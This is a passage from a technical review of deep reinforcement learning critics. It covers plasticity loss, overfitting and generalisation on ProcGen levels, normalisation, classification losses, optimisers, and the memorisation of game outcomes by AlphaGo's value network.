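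The proposed remedy is to sample recent transitions more often. A transition's weight starts at 1 and falls linearly with age to a minimum:

$$\text{weight} = \max\big(w_{\min},\; 1 - \text{age}/T\big)$$

With $T$ = 100,000 steps and a minimum weight of 0.1, a transition collected 50,000 steps ago has half the weight of a new one, and anything older than 90,000 steps has a weight of 0.1. Favouring recent transitions in this way raised returns on a humanoid running task by 17.3% to 30.1%, with the largest gain at five updates per environment step. Favouring old transitions produced smaller gradients and lower returns than uniform sampling.

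The reverse test confirms that the age of the data matters, but favouring recent data could raise returns without restoring any plasticity. Recent data come from policies close to the current one, and Wu and colleagues prove that the agent's performance depends on the Bellman errors along the paths of the current and best policies. Favouring recent data can also narrow the range of data, which generally led to worse policies in the small problems that Fu and colleagues studied in 2019.

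### Is plasticity loss the cause of poor returns?

In their finger-spinning experiment, Hussing and colleagues repeated the heavy early training used by Nikishin and colleagues, and the critic's values exploded. This result counts against overfitting as the explanation, because the critics did not fit even their training data. The agents could also still learn afterwards, although they needed many more samples. In some runs, the values fell sharply after the explosion and the features lost rank, and some of these agents remained stuck.

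Hussing and colleagues then compared resets with their own remedy, which rescales the critic's features. On 15 robot tasks, rescaling with 8 updates per environment step did about as well as resets with 32. If overfitting to early data were the main problem, limiting the size of the features should not have helped this much. However, rescaling may also help in ways other than preventing explosions, and they say only that their results partly call the overfitting explanation into question.

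Nikishin and colleagues had already reported cases of both kinds. In one run, the critic's values exploded and did not return to normal for hundreds of thousands of steps. In another, where the agent had to swing up a pole and earned reward only for succeeding, the critic learned nothing useful although about 2% of the recorded episodes had reached the goal. Resets solved both problems, but exploding values can't explain the second. Exploding values and loss of plasticity may also be connected, because exploding values create large target offsets, which reduced plasticity in Lyle and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

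Separating plasticity from returns requires measuring each independently. Maheshwari and colleagues, like several earlier papers, use performance as a proxy for plasticity, so they cannot separate the two. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) instead adds random offsets to a critic's current predictions and measures the fraction of the resulting error that a fixed amount of training removes. The initial mean squared error is about 0.5, so a critic that reduces it to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8.

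In one experiment, SAC agents trained on three robot tasks with different amounts of noise in the observations or actions. On the four-legged running task, most runs that did no better than random actions had lost nearly all their plasticity, and observation noise made this more common. On an easier two-legged running task, noise tended to preserve plasticity, but the more plastic agents had slightly lower returns. Averaged over the tasks, resets gave the highest returns at every level of observation noise, and their advantage grew with the noise. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made the results worse.

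Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that exploding values matter more than gradual plasticity loss in the hardest settings. Under the strongest observation noise, the values of ordinary SAC agents exploded on the four-legged task. But on a humanoid walking task with the same noise, values did not explode and agents often failed with only mild plasticity loss, so neither explanation accounts for those failures. Observation noise also hides part of the true state from the agent, which limits its performance however well its network can learn.

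## Why do agents fail in environments they were not trained on?

An agent can win every level it trained on and still lose on new levels of the same game. Some of this failure would occur even with a perfect optimiser, because a few hundred training levels often don't determine how a new level works, and a policy that is optimal on all of them can do badly on a new one. Networks that predict values also overfit in a way specific to value prediction.

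### Perfect scores on familiar levels

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained actor-critic agents on small grid mazes, where an agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative ones. The best agents earned the maximum reward on their training mazes, whether they trained on 10 mazes or 10,000. Their rewards on new mazes varied widely and rose with the number of training mazes, and agents trained on only 10 did badly.

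The experimenters also adapted the random-label test from image classification by randomly flipping the signs of objects' rewards in the training mazes. When half the signs are flipped, an object's appearance carries no information about its reward. Agents trained on few mazes still earned close to the maximum reward in those mazes, so they must have memorised them individually. Random starting positions and randomly repeated actions, two common precautions in Atari research, did not reliably prevent this memorisation.

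In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalise. In their game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. They also used randomly generated mazes in which the agent sees only nearby cells. The table gives the percentage of levels that PPO agents solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun: training | CoinRun: new | Mazes: training | Mazes: new |
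|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | Not tested | Not tested |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | Not tested | Not tested | 98.6 | 97.7 |

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProcGen, a set of 16 games, to run such tests more widely. Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all of the games, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The recommended test uses only 500 training levels, or 200 in the easier mode, so the training levels probably lack, by design, some of the information agents need to generalise.

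In another experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order, much as in Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. A high score on a fixed sequence of levels is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle new ones.

The ProcGen benchmark remains unsolved. In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) tested a PPO agent whose features lie in a curved space suited to branching sequences of states. Its interquartile mean score on new ProcGen levels was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is either the theoretical maximum or the best score found in practice.

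Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with random play on the same levels. In Heist, where the reward is 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise, agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on their training levels, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, against 3.15 for random play, so their training gave them no measurable advantage there.

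More varied training can prevent such failures. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) describes a drone-racing policy trained on diverse simulated tracks. The policy flies unseen tracks, in simulation and on real hardware, without further training.

### When the best training policy is the wrong one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that many of these failures would remain even with perfect optimisation. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in each zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map or peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every training zoo's map correctly, so following the map is optimal in training. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would be better, but training for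 the highest return has taught it not to peek.

Let $D$ stand for everything the agent has seen in training, and $P(M \mid D)$ for the probability that $M$ is the true environment given $D$. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return on new levels is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[\,J_M(\pi)\,]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its return in environment $M$. So a policy should do well on average across all the environments that fit the training levels. The agent doesn't know which of them it is in, even if the screen shows everything that a fully informed player would need. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed decision process in which the hidden part is the identity of the environment.

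A small example has two training levels and one test level, each with two doors and a sign. Opening the correct door ends the level. Each wrong attempt gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it was, up to a limit of 20 attempts. In the first training level, the sign is a red square and the left door is correct. In the second, the sign is a blue circle and the right door is correct. The sign in the test level is a red circle, so the left door is correct if the rule depends on colour, and the right door is correct if it depends on shape. Both rules fit the training levels, so we assume they are equally likely.

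| Policy on the test level | Return if colour decides | Return if shape decides | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the left door | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Pick a door at random each time | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open the left door, then the right one if that fails | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

All three policies can open the correct door immediately in both training levels, so their training returns are identical. A player who knew the rule would score 0 on the test level. Without that knowledge, no policy can average better than −0.5, so missing information accounts for half a point of the loss. The first policy loses another 9.5 points by repeating a choice that has already failed.

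The problem remains even when the agent is fairly sure of the rule. If colour decides with probability 0.8, always opening the left door still averages −4, while switching after a mistake averages −0.2. An agent without memory does best by opening the left door two thirds of the time, which averages −0.8. This follows from Ghosh and colleagues' result that the best memoryless policy in such guessing tasks picks each answer in proportion to the square root of its probability. A classifier gets only one guess, so it should always give the most likely answer.

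### Repeating a wrong guess

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on images of clothing. The agent guesses an image's label until it is correct, and receives a reward of −1 for each wrong guess. They trained a deep Q-network on 10,000 images. When its first guess on a new image was wrong, it kept making the same guess. A variant that used the network's first guess and then guessed at random performed equally well in training but better on new images. The replay buffer contained every possible transition from the training images, so poor exploration can't explain the network's worse performance on new ones.

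For ProcGen, the researchers trained four PPO agents on overlapping random selections of the training levels. A penalty discouraged each agent from straying too far from a combined policy, which keeps any action that at least one agent favours. This method scored higher than ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four games. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training until it was lower than at random initialisation, and the new method avoided this decline. The results fit the argument, but ensembles can improve generalisation for other reasons too, and four agents trained without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less.

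A reported generalisation gap can depend on how the agent picks its actions during testing. In Keshari's tests on the game Miner, agents that sampled actions from their policy's probabilities averaged 5.93 on new levels, about five times the score of random play. When the same agents always took their most probable action, they averaged 0.60, about half the score of random play. This is possibly because a fixed choice can make an agent repeat a failing route forever, but Keshari did not isolate the cause. In the game Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better than sampling. Nine of the twelve ProcGen codebases that Keshari audited do not explicitly set how the agent picks actions in the code that runs the test.

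Randomness can also help during training. Cobbe and colleagues found that making the agent's actions more random in CoinRun improved generalisation more than weight penalties or altered images did. But Ghosh and colleagues proved that an agent can perform arbitrarily poorly if the randomness is unrelated to what it is unsure about.

### Values depend on more than the best action does

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified value prediction as a source of overfitting. In the ProcGen game Ninja, the goal is always to the right. Two levels can start with equivalent scenes that call for the same action, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the goal and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first scene has a value of about 7.9 and the second about 6.1. Only incidental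 details such as the background distinguish the scenes, so an accurate value network has to use them to recognise the level. If the policy shares that network, its choices may also depend on those details.

Simply separating the policy and value networks leads to poor learning, because the policy's own gradients are too noisy to produce good features from images. Raileanu and Fergus's method, DAAC, therefore trains the policy network to predict advantages as well. A longer level lowers the values of all actions together, so their advantages depend less on its length than their values do. A second version, IDAAC, also discourages policy features that reveal which of two screens came first in an episode.

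The main comparison included PPG, an earlier method that also has a separate value network but periodically trains the policy network to predict values. All agents trained on 200 levels of each game. The scores below are relative to PPO, which scores 100 in each column.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

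PPG did better on the training levels but worse on new ones. In further tests on four games, Raileanu and Fergus kept DAAC's separate value network but made the policy network predict values instead of advantages. Returns on new levels fell, as they did when a single network predicted both values and advantages. This is good evidence that learning to predict values harms the policy's features. It isn't evidence that bootstrapping does harm, because DAAC's value network learns from the discounted rewards the agent actually collected.

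The correlational evidence is weaker. PPO agents trained on more levels had larger value losses and generalised better. But additional levels both make values harder to fit and give the agent more information, so the correlation doesn't show that fitting values less closely improves generalisation.

### The pattern of pessimism

Offline methods often deliberately underestimate the values of actions missing from the data. Some researchers recommend underestimating them as little as possible so that the agent generalises better. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) found in *Generalization in offline RL* that the pattern of the underestimates matters more than their size.

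The researchers used the robot-arm task from Weltevrede's earlier work on ensembles, in which the arm's shoulder can lie anywhere on a circle. Rotating the scene doesn't change which joint movements are best. They trained networks on fixed, deliberately pessimistic target values for four shoulder positions a quarter turn apart, then tested them on new positions. The underestimates were the same at all four positions for symmetric targets but differed between positions for asymmetric ones. The best possible return on this task is about 1.

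| Largest underestimate | Symmetric: training | Symmetric: new | Asymmetric: training | Asymmetric: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

In the third row, both kinds of network acted perfectly in training, but only those with symmetric targets did so at new positions. Both kinds were trained on the same positions without bootstrapping, so the difference must come from the targets' structure. Symmetric pessimism even helped, possibly because it widened the gap in value between the best action and the rest. Weltevrede and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks and a large enough gap, symmetric targets very probably lead to optimal behaviour at new positions, however large the underestimates. In real offline learning, the pattern of underestimates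 depends on which actions the dataset covers and is not guaranteed to be symmetric.

### Same data, different learning procedure

If an agent improves when it is trained on more levels, the cause of its earlier failure is still unclear, because extra levels both supply missing information and rule out some of the bad solutions that training might otherwise have reached. A better test is to keep the data fixed and change only the learning procedure. If the second procedure does better on unseen levels, the data were sufficient for that result, and the first procedure found a worse solution.

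Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL, an offline actor-critic method, on recordings of mixed quality from a single shoulder position. The agent scored 0.34 at new positions. Adding copies of the recordings rotated by quarter turns raised the score to 0.68, but these copies add the information that rotation doesn't matter. A third version trained on the original recordings, with a penalty whenever the policy's output differed between a recorded scene and its rotated copy. It scored 0.96. The last two versions used the same recordings and rotations, so the difference of 0.28 comes from the learning procedure. This is one small task with a known symmetry, and the result may not carry over to games whose relevant symmetries are unknown.

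A similar comparison in CoinRun used 500 training levels. A three-layer network solved 70.5% of new levels and a deeper one solved 80.3%, although both solved about 98% or more of the training levels. The smaller network's failure rate on new levels was therefore nearly ten percentage points higher than it needed to be with that number of training levels. This comparison is less controlled than one with recordings, because each agent collects its own experience within the levels. The distilled students also outperformed their PPO teachers on new ProcGen levels without learning from additional levels, which suggests that the teachers' training found solutions that generalise worse than others available.

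A negative result is harder to interpret because, if every procedure fails, the information may be missing or researchers may not have found the right procedure yet. They can tell which only when they know the best achievable result. In the two-door example, no policy can average better than −0.5, and in the mazes where Zhang and colleagues flipped half the rewards, good performance on new mazes was impossible by design.

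## Do larger networks, other losses and other optimisers remove the failures?

Changing the architecture, loss or optimiser can make value learning work much better, even with bootstrapped targets. Such changes have stopped many critics' values from exploding and have removed much of the decline in performance that used to come with larger networks. These successes are weaker evidence about what caused the failures than researchers often assume, because very different changes help with the same failures, and most of the experiments measured only return in the training environment.

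### How layer normalisation limits predicted values

Layer normalisation rescales the values inside a hidden layer, separately for each input. Suppose the layer's $k$ units have values $h_1, \dots, h_k$ with mean $\bar h$ and standard deviation $s$. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, by Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, analyses the version

$$\mathrm{LN}_i(h) = \frac{h_i - \bar h}{\sqrt{k}\,s}$$

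The rescaled values always form a vector of length 1. For example, four units with values of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become −0.53, −0.27, 0 and 0.80, and so do 100, 200, 300 and 600. If the critic's prediction is a weighted sum of these rescaled values, its size can't exceed the length of the weight vector. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, pointed out that such a limit also holds for actions outside the dataset. An ordinary ReLU network becomes a linear function far from the data, so its predictions can keep growing with distance.

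Gallici and colleagues used this limit to prove that TD learning can converge without a target network, even on off-policy data. Consider a small change to the weights that shifts the prediction for a recorded pair by $a$ and the prediction for the next pair by $b$. The target then shifts by $\gamma b$. Off-policy data threaten stability when the average of

$$\gamma ab - a^2$$

is positive, which means that the targets tend to run away from the predictions. In the earlier example with gradients of $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$, this quantity was 1.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Whatever $a$ is, the quantity is at most $\gamma^2b^2/4$, so a limit on $b$ is enough to control it. For a unit change in the output weights, layer normalisation keeps $b$ at or below 1. The quantity is then at most about 0.245 at $\gamma = 0.99$, whichever policy collected the data. A slightly stronger penalty on the output weights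 cancels this remainder, and the other sources of instability shrink as the layer gets wider.

The theorem holds only for sufficiently wide layers, and a strong penalty pulls the solution towards zero. Convergence also doesn't guarantee correct values. Both faulty critics in the bus-engine example predicted values below 15, so a limit of 20 would have allowed either one.

Layer normalisation plus a small penalty stopped the divergence on Baird's counterexample, and most of the effect came from the normalisation. Gallici and colleagues then built PQN, a form of Q-learning with no target network or large replay buffer. It learns from many copies of the environment running in parallel, and it reached human-level scores on 40 of 57 Atari games. Layer normalisation significantly raised its scores in tests on ten games. Targets that mixed in several real rewards ($\lambda = 0.65$) also did much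 better than one-step targets, so even a normalised critic gained from relying less on its own predictions. Adding a buffer of a million past transitions did not change final performance.

The best evidence that layer normalisation works by limiting extrapolation comes from offline learning. Yue and colleagues trained several methods on random subsets of nine robot datasets. With 1% of the transitions, where targets often depend on unfamiliar states and actions, layer normalisation raised CQL's total score from about 50 to 300. With all the transitions, it made little difference. On a walking task, dropout and a penalty on large weights failed to stop the values from diverging. Layer normalisation also let online SAC agents learn without a target network on two tasks, where unnormalised agents scored near zero. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that adding layer normalisation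 to the critic made another offline method more stable on two tasks, with three runs each.

Later architectures combine normalisation with other techniques. BRO, from 2024, uses large critics, strong regularisation and optimistic exploration. Its critics have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. SimBa also normalises the agent's observations. Its successor, SimbaV2, holds weights and features at a fixed length, which prevents the weight growth that, as described earlier, shrinks the effective learning rate.

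### Deep networks whose gradients vanish

Layer normalisation isn't enough to make very deep critics work. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer and colleagues started from PQN, which already uses layer normalisation, and varied the depth and width of the layers that follow the image-processing ones. The networks had 2.4 million to 80 million parameters. On two Atari games, only the shallow networks earned high returns. In the deeper ones, returns and gradients collapsed.

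Gradients can vanish in deep networks because backpropagation multiplies them by one factor per layer. If each of ten layers halves the gradient, only about a thousandth of it reaches the first. This can't fully explain the failures, because deep image classifiers train well. As a control, the researchers trained networks with the same kinds of layers on CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, networks of every depth and width fitted the data, and their gradients stayed stable. When the researchers periodically shuffled the labels, the shallow networks partly recovered after each shuffle, while the deep ones collapsed and their gradients shrank. Depth therefore did harm only when the targets changed, and this happened without any bootstrapping.

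Two remedies, each on its own, kept deep networks trainable on ten Atari games. The first sends the image features directly to every later layer, so that gradients have a short path back. The second replaces the optimiser with Kron, which uses approximate information about the loss's curvature. With both remedies, PQN improved on 90% of the full set of 57 games, by a median of 83.27%. PPO improved on about 84% of the games, by a median of 31.4%, although it also gained layer normalisation.

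Further tests on the largest networks suggest that the update steps had become too small. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the combined remedy averaged 0.58 over ten games. Eight alternatives, including other activation functions, weight penalties and learning-rate schedules, averaged between −0.27 and −0.22. Raising the learning rate to twelve times the default recovered almost half of the difference on its own, with an average of 0.16.

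The remedies also helped in offline training, where the data never change. When Creus Castanyer and colleagues added them to the methods that Park and colleagues had tested on long robot tasks, several came close to the best possible performance in the giant humanoid maze, where the original versions had mostly failed. Multi-step targets had also improved results on these tasks, so we can't tell from the original failures how much of the problem came from the targets alone.

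### A flat loss is not a good sign here

Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured curvature as the trace of the Hessian of the TD loss. It was high only in shallow networks, which also earned high returns, while the deep networks that failed had almost no curvature. Under the flat-minima hypothesis, the deep networks should have generalised better than the shallow ones.

A network with three weights, output $abc$ and a target of 1 shows how the loss can be flat where the fit is poor. Take half the squared error as the loss. At $(1,1,1)$ the network fits perfectly, and the trace of the Hessian is 3. At $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ the output is only 0.001, but the trace is 0.0003. The loss is flat there because the output hardly responds to the weights, which also makes the network learn very slowly. The flat-minima hypothesis compares solutions that already fit the data, whereas these critics were flat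 because they had stopped learning.

Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025), in *XQC*, seem to have found the opposite, since their critics with lower maximum curvature earned higher returns. They compared 12 critic designs, which combined three kinds of normalisation, two losses, and weights with or without a fixed length, on a task where a simulated dog learns to trot. Designs with a lower condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature in absolute size, also tended to earn higher returns. With a ratio of 100, for example, a step size that is safe in the direction of largest curvature makes progress about 100 times too slow in the direction of smallest curvature.

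The two studies measured different properties of curvature. A trace near zero can mean that the gradients have vanished, whereas a low condition number means that the curvature is similar in all directions. Both studies found correlations between curvature and returns, so neither establishes that curvature causes the differences in returns. But they do show that "flatter is better" is too simple a rule for critics.

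The studies of normalisation disagree more directly. Palenicek and colleagues got their best results with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its average over a batch of examples. Across 55 robot tasks, replacing it with layer normalisation reduced performance more than any other change they tested. In PQN, using batch normalisation throughout the network could lower Atari scores. Yue and colleagues had also seen it make values oscillate, and suggested this was because the value and target networks shared averages although their actions came from different distributions. Palenicek and colleagues avoid this mismatch by calculating the averages over current and next state-action pairs together, but similar modifications made PQN worse, so the disagreement remains.

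### Network size and sparsity

A network can have many units but few connections. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated size from connectivity by deleting randomly chosen weights once, before training. They used SimBa networks on the hardest dog and humanoid tasks in a standard simulated robotics benchmark. Ordinary networks got worse once they grew beyond about 17 million parameters. Larger sparse networks outperformed the best ordinary network while having the same number of trainable weights.

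The benefit of removing weights depended on the network's size. In networks that started with about 109 million parameters, removing more weights generally raised returns, by up to 40% on some tasks. At SimBa's default size of 4.5 million, removing a few weights helped slightly and removing many did harm. So a shortage of trainable weights didn't cause these large networks to fail.

The large ordinary critics lost effective rank, accumulated dormant units and had collapsing gradients. Sparsity prevented these problems and also reduced interference between the gradients for different training examples. Less interference was associated with higher returns in these experiments, but Ma and colleagues measured returns on the training tasks, where memorising like a lookup table would do little harm.

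*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a second paper from the same group, compared how well the parts of a single agent scale. An encoder learned to predict rewards, next states and the ends of episodes. A critic learned values from the encoder's output by TD learning, and an actor learned the policy. With layer normalisation and residual connections, the encoder could grow by orders of magnitude under ordinary training without harming performance. The critic grew successfully only when the researchers also made it sparse and let its connections change during training.

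The encoder and the critic learned from the same changing experience, so changing experience alone can't explain why only the critic got worse with size. The critic's bootstrapped targets are an obvious possible cause, but its inputs also changed as the encoder learned. Training a critic on Monte Carlo returns in the same agent would be a stricter test of whether bootstrapping is responsible.

The box-moving comparison by Bortkiewicz and colleagues is one of the few tests of network size that measured success on new tasks rather than training returns. Critic size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning. The small critics had two layers of 256 units, while the large ones had two residual blocks, each with four layers of 1,024 units. Two of the three methods that gained most from the larger critic learned from Monte Carlo returns, so size doesn't help only by correcting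 a fault of bootstrapping.

The large critics also had a different activation function and residual connections, which the small ones lacked, so some of the gain may come from the architecture. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared sizes only on the task where the agent had already met all the individual states in training and only needed to reach familiar goals from new starting points. They did not try larger critics on the diagonal task, where the Q-network failed with four boxes and agents often wandered into arrangements of boxes that they had never seen. The result is good evidence that larger critics can recombine familiar experience, but it does not show whether they do better in unfamiliar states. Increasing size alone had also failed on Park and colleagues' long tasks, even at 591 million parameters.

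### Predicting a value by classification

Most critics output a single number and learn by reducing its squared error. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) proposed treating the problem as classification instead. They divide the range of possible values into bins, and the critic outputs a probability for each. Its prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities.

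Training needs a target probability for every bin. The simplest choice puts all the probability on the nearest bin, but that rounds the target. A method called HL-Gauss spreads it over neighbouring bins. *Start Classifying* (2026) gives the formula for a target $y$ and bin centres $z_i$ as

$$q_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(z_i - y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the spread. Suppose the bin centres are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, $\sigma$ is 0.75, and the TD target is 5.4.

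| Bin centre | 3 or less | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.3% | 9.3% | 46.1% | 38.6% | 5.5% | 0.1% |

The weighted average of the centres is 5.40, so the spreading hardly changes the target. The critic then learns to match these probabilities, $q_i$, with its own, $p_i$, by minimising the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, the usual loss for image classifiers.

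Farebrother and colleagues tested the idea on Atari games, robot manipulation, chess and Wordle. Palenicek and colleagues cite the work as showing better performance and stability. The target of 5.4 is still bootstrapped, so any gain comes from how the critic fits its targets rather than how those targets are produced.

One of several explanations for the gain is that cross-entropy limits the size of the gradients. If the critic predicts 5.4 and the target jumps to 900, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to the prediction is about 895 in size. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the network's outputs is never longer than $\sqrt2$. When Palenicek and colleagues used squared error with fixed-length weights, the effective learning rate grew about tenfold during training, whereas it stayed nearly constant with cross-entropy.

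The bins also limit the predictions, since an average of bin centres can't lie outside their range. In the humanoid maze, no true value was above 0, so bins that stopped at 0 would have ruled out the one-step critics' predictions of over 900. But choosing a suitable range requires some knowledge of the true values or a way of rescaling the rewards.

A third explanation applies even without a deep network. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) proves that mean absolute error is a better guide to the quality of the resulting policy than mean squared error, and that cross-entropy losses are better aligned with absolute error. For example, a critic that is off by 10 in one state out of 100 has the same mean squared error as one that is off by 1 in every state. But its mean absolute error is 0.1 rather than 1, and it can lead to bad choices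 in only one state. In the paper's experiments with linear value functions, cross-entropy methods can outperform squared-error methods. A linear critic has fixed features and no hidden layers, so better features and healthier gradients can't explain that gain.

In the tests on 55 robot tasks, replacing cross-entropy with squared error caused the second-largest fall in performance, after changing the normalisation. But XQC's critic predicts a whole distribution of returns rather than a blurred version of one target, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of classification itself.

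### Adam's memory and second-order optimisers

Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt v$, where $m$ is a running average of recent gradients and $v$ a running average of their squares. With its standard settings, each step keeps 90% of the old $m$ and 99.9% of the old $v$. These averages are useful while the loss stays the same. In value learning, each refresh of the target network creates a new loss, but the averages still contain gradients from the old one.

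Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time, and a refresh changes it to −1. The average $m$ stays positive for six more steps, so those updates move the weight the wrong way. The average $v$ takes much longer to adjust. If the gradient falls from 10 to 0.1, the updates after 1,000 steps are still about 60 times smaller than those of a newly started Adam.

In 2023, Kavosh Asadi, Rasool Fakoor and Shoham Sabach studied resetting the optimiser's averages without resetting the network's weights. Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite this work as showing that stale averages can hinder learning. Resetting only the optimiser is a much more specific test of the cause than resetting the network's weights.

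The optimiser also affects how fast values explode. With plain SGD, self-excitation made a small critic's values infinite at a predictable step. Yue and colleagues proved that with Adam, the weights instead grow linearly with the number of steps, and the values grow as that number to the power of the network's depth. In experiments with three-layer critics, the values grew roughly as the cube of the number of steps. The condition for divergence is the same for both optimisers, so in this theory Adam slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

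Second-order optimisers address unequal curvature by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, which makes steps longer in flat directions and shorter in steep ones. Adam, by contrast, can only adjust each weight separately. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have about 69 billion entries. Kronecker-factored methods therefore approximate it with two matrices that have about half a million entries in total.

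Replacing AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with Kron let SimBa agents improve with size on tasks where larger agents had previously done worse. Two other curvature-based optimisers, Shampoo and Apollo, performed poorly in the Atari experiments despite extensive tuning, so using curvature is not enough. SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, has had mixed results. In *Error whitening* (2026), it learned a good policy by fitted Q-iteration on one simple task with less than a tenth of the data AdamW needed. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) found that SOAP gave no consistent gain over Adam in either of two policy-optimisation methods, on two robot tasks with five runs each.

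Very few of these experiments used plain SGD, though Yue and colleagues did use it to train their small exploding critic. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain SGD worked surprisingly well in reinforcement learning for language models, but that experiment trained a policy, not a value network. Most evidence on how critics generalise therefore comes from training with Adam and its relatives, whose implicit regularisation differs from SGD's even in supervised learning.

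### What a successful remedy proves

Layer normalisation limits extrapolation, but it also keeps units active and reduces the damage from large target offsets. Cross-entropy limits gradients and predictions and changes which errors count most. When one of these changes works, any of its effects could be responsible. The offline results with 1% of the data are more convincing than most, because layer normalisation helped most where the proposed cause should have been strongest.

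If two remedies act on the same cause, the second should add little once the first is in place. Ma and colleagues found that network resets greatly helped their large ordinary networks but didn't help the large sparse ones. Resets and sparsity therefore probably correct some of the same damage, although the sparse agents may also have had less room to improve. By contrast, removing any one of XQC's three main components lowered its performance, so each adds something the other two don't. Skip connections and Kron also did better together than separately on Atari, so a single fault doesn't easily explain all these results.

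Higher returns may also have little to do with the quality of the solution, because in online learning a changed network may explore better and so collect better data. Berseth proposes separating exploration from the use of existing experience by comparing an agent's average return with the best episodes it has already produced. In several Atari games and other tasks, agents fell well short of their own best episodes, and the gap did not shrink with more training. When he added a bonus for exploring, the gap grew, because the agents found better episodes faster than they learned to repeat them. Luck may explain some of the gap in environments with random events, but the gap was also large in a version of Space Invaders with no randomness. Berseth leaves open whether recent changes to networks and regularisation mainly improve exploration or the use of existing experience.

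## Do the failures occur without bootstrapping, including in language models?

A critic can learn only from final outcomes instead of bootstrapping. Its updates then follow the gradient of a real loss and its mistakes can't re-enter its targets, which rules out several of the failures described so far. But critics trained this way have still memorised their training data, ranked actions badly and missed sharp changes in value. This matters for language models, because many of their critics learn from final outcomes and many recent training methods have no critic at all.

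### How AlphaGo's value network memorised games

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a value network that predicted the winner from a single board position. Its developers first trained this network on complete games between strong human players, labelling every position with the winner of its game. They then switched to games the program had played against itself and took only one position from each.

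| Training data | Mean squared error in training | Mean squared error on test positions |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, many positions from each | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play games, one position from each | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The developers concluded that the network had memorised the outcomes of the human games. As the online guide *AlphaGo* explains, consecutive positions in a game are nearly identical and have the same label, so the network could lower its training loss by recognising the game instead of judging the position. Both datasets had about 30 million positions, but the human positions came from only about 160,000 games, and the self-play data contained nearly 200 times as many separate outcomes.

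Suppose Black wins 60% of games from positions of a certain kind, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A network that always predicts 0.6 has a mean squared error of 0.24. A network that memorises the winner of each training game has a training error of 0. If it also predicts only 0 or 1 for new games, and predicts 1 for a random 60% of them, its error on those games is 0.48.

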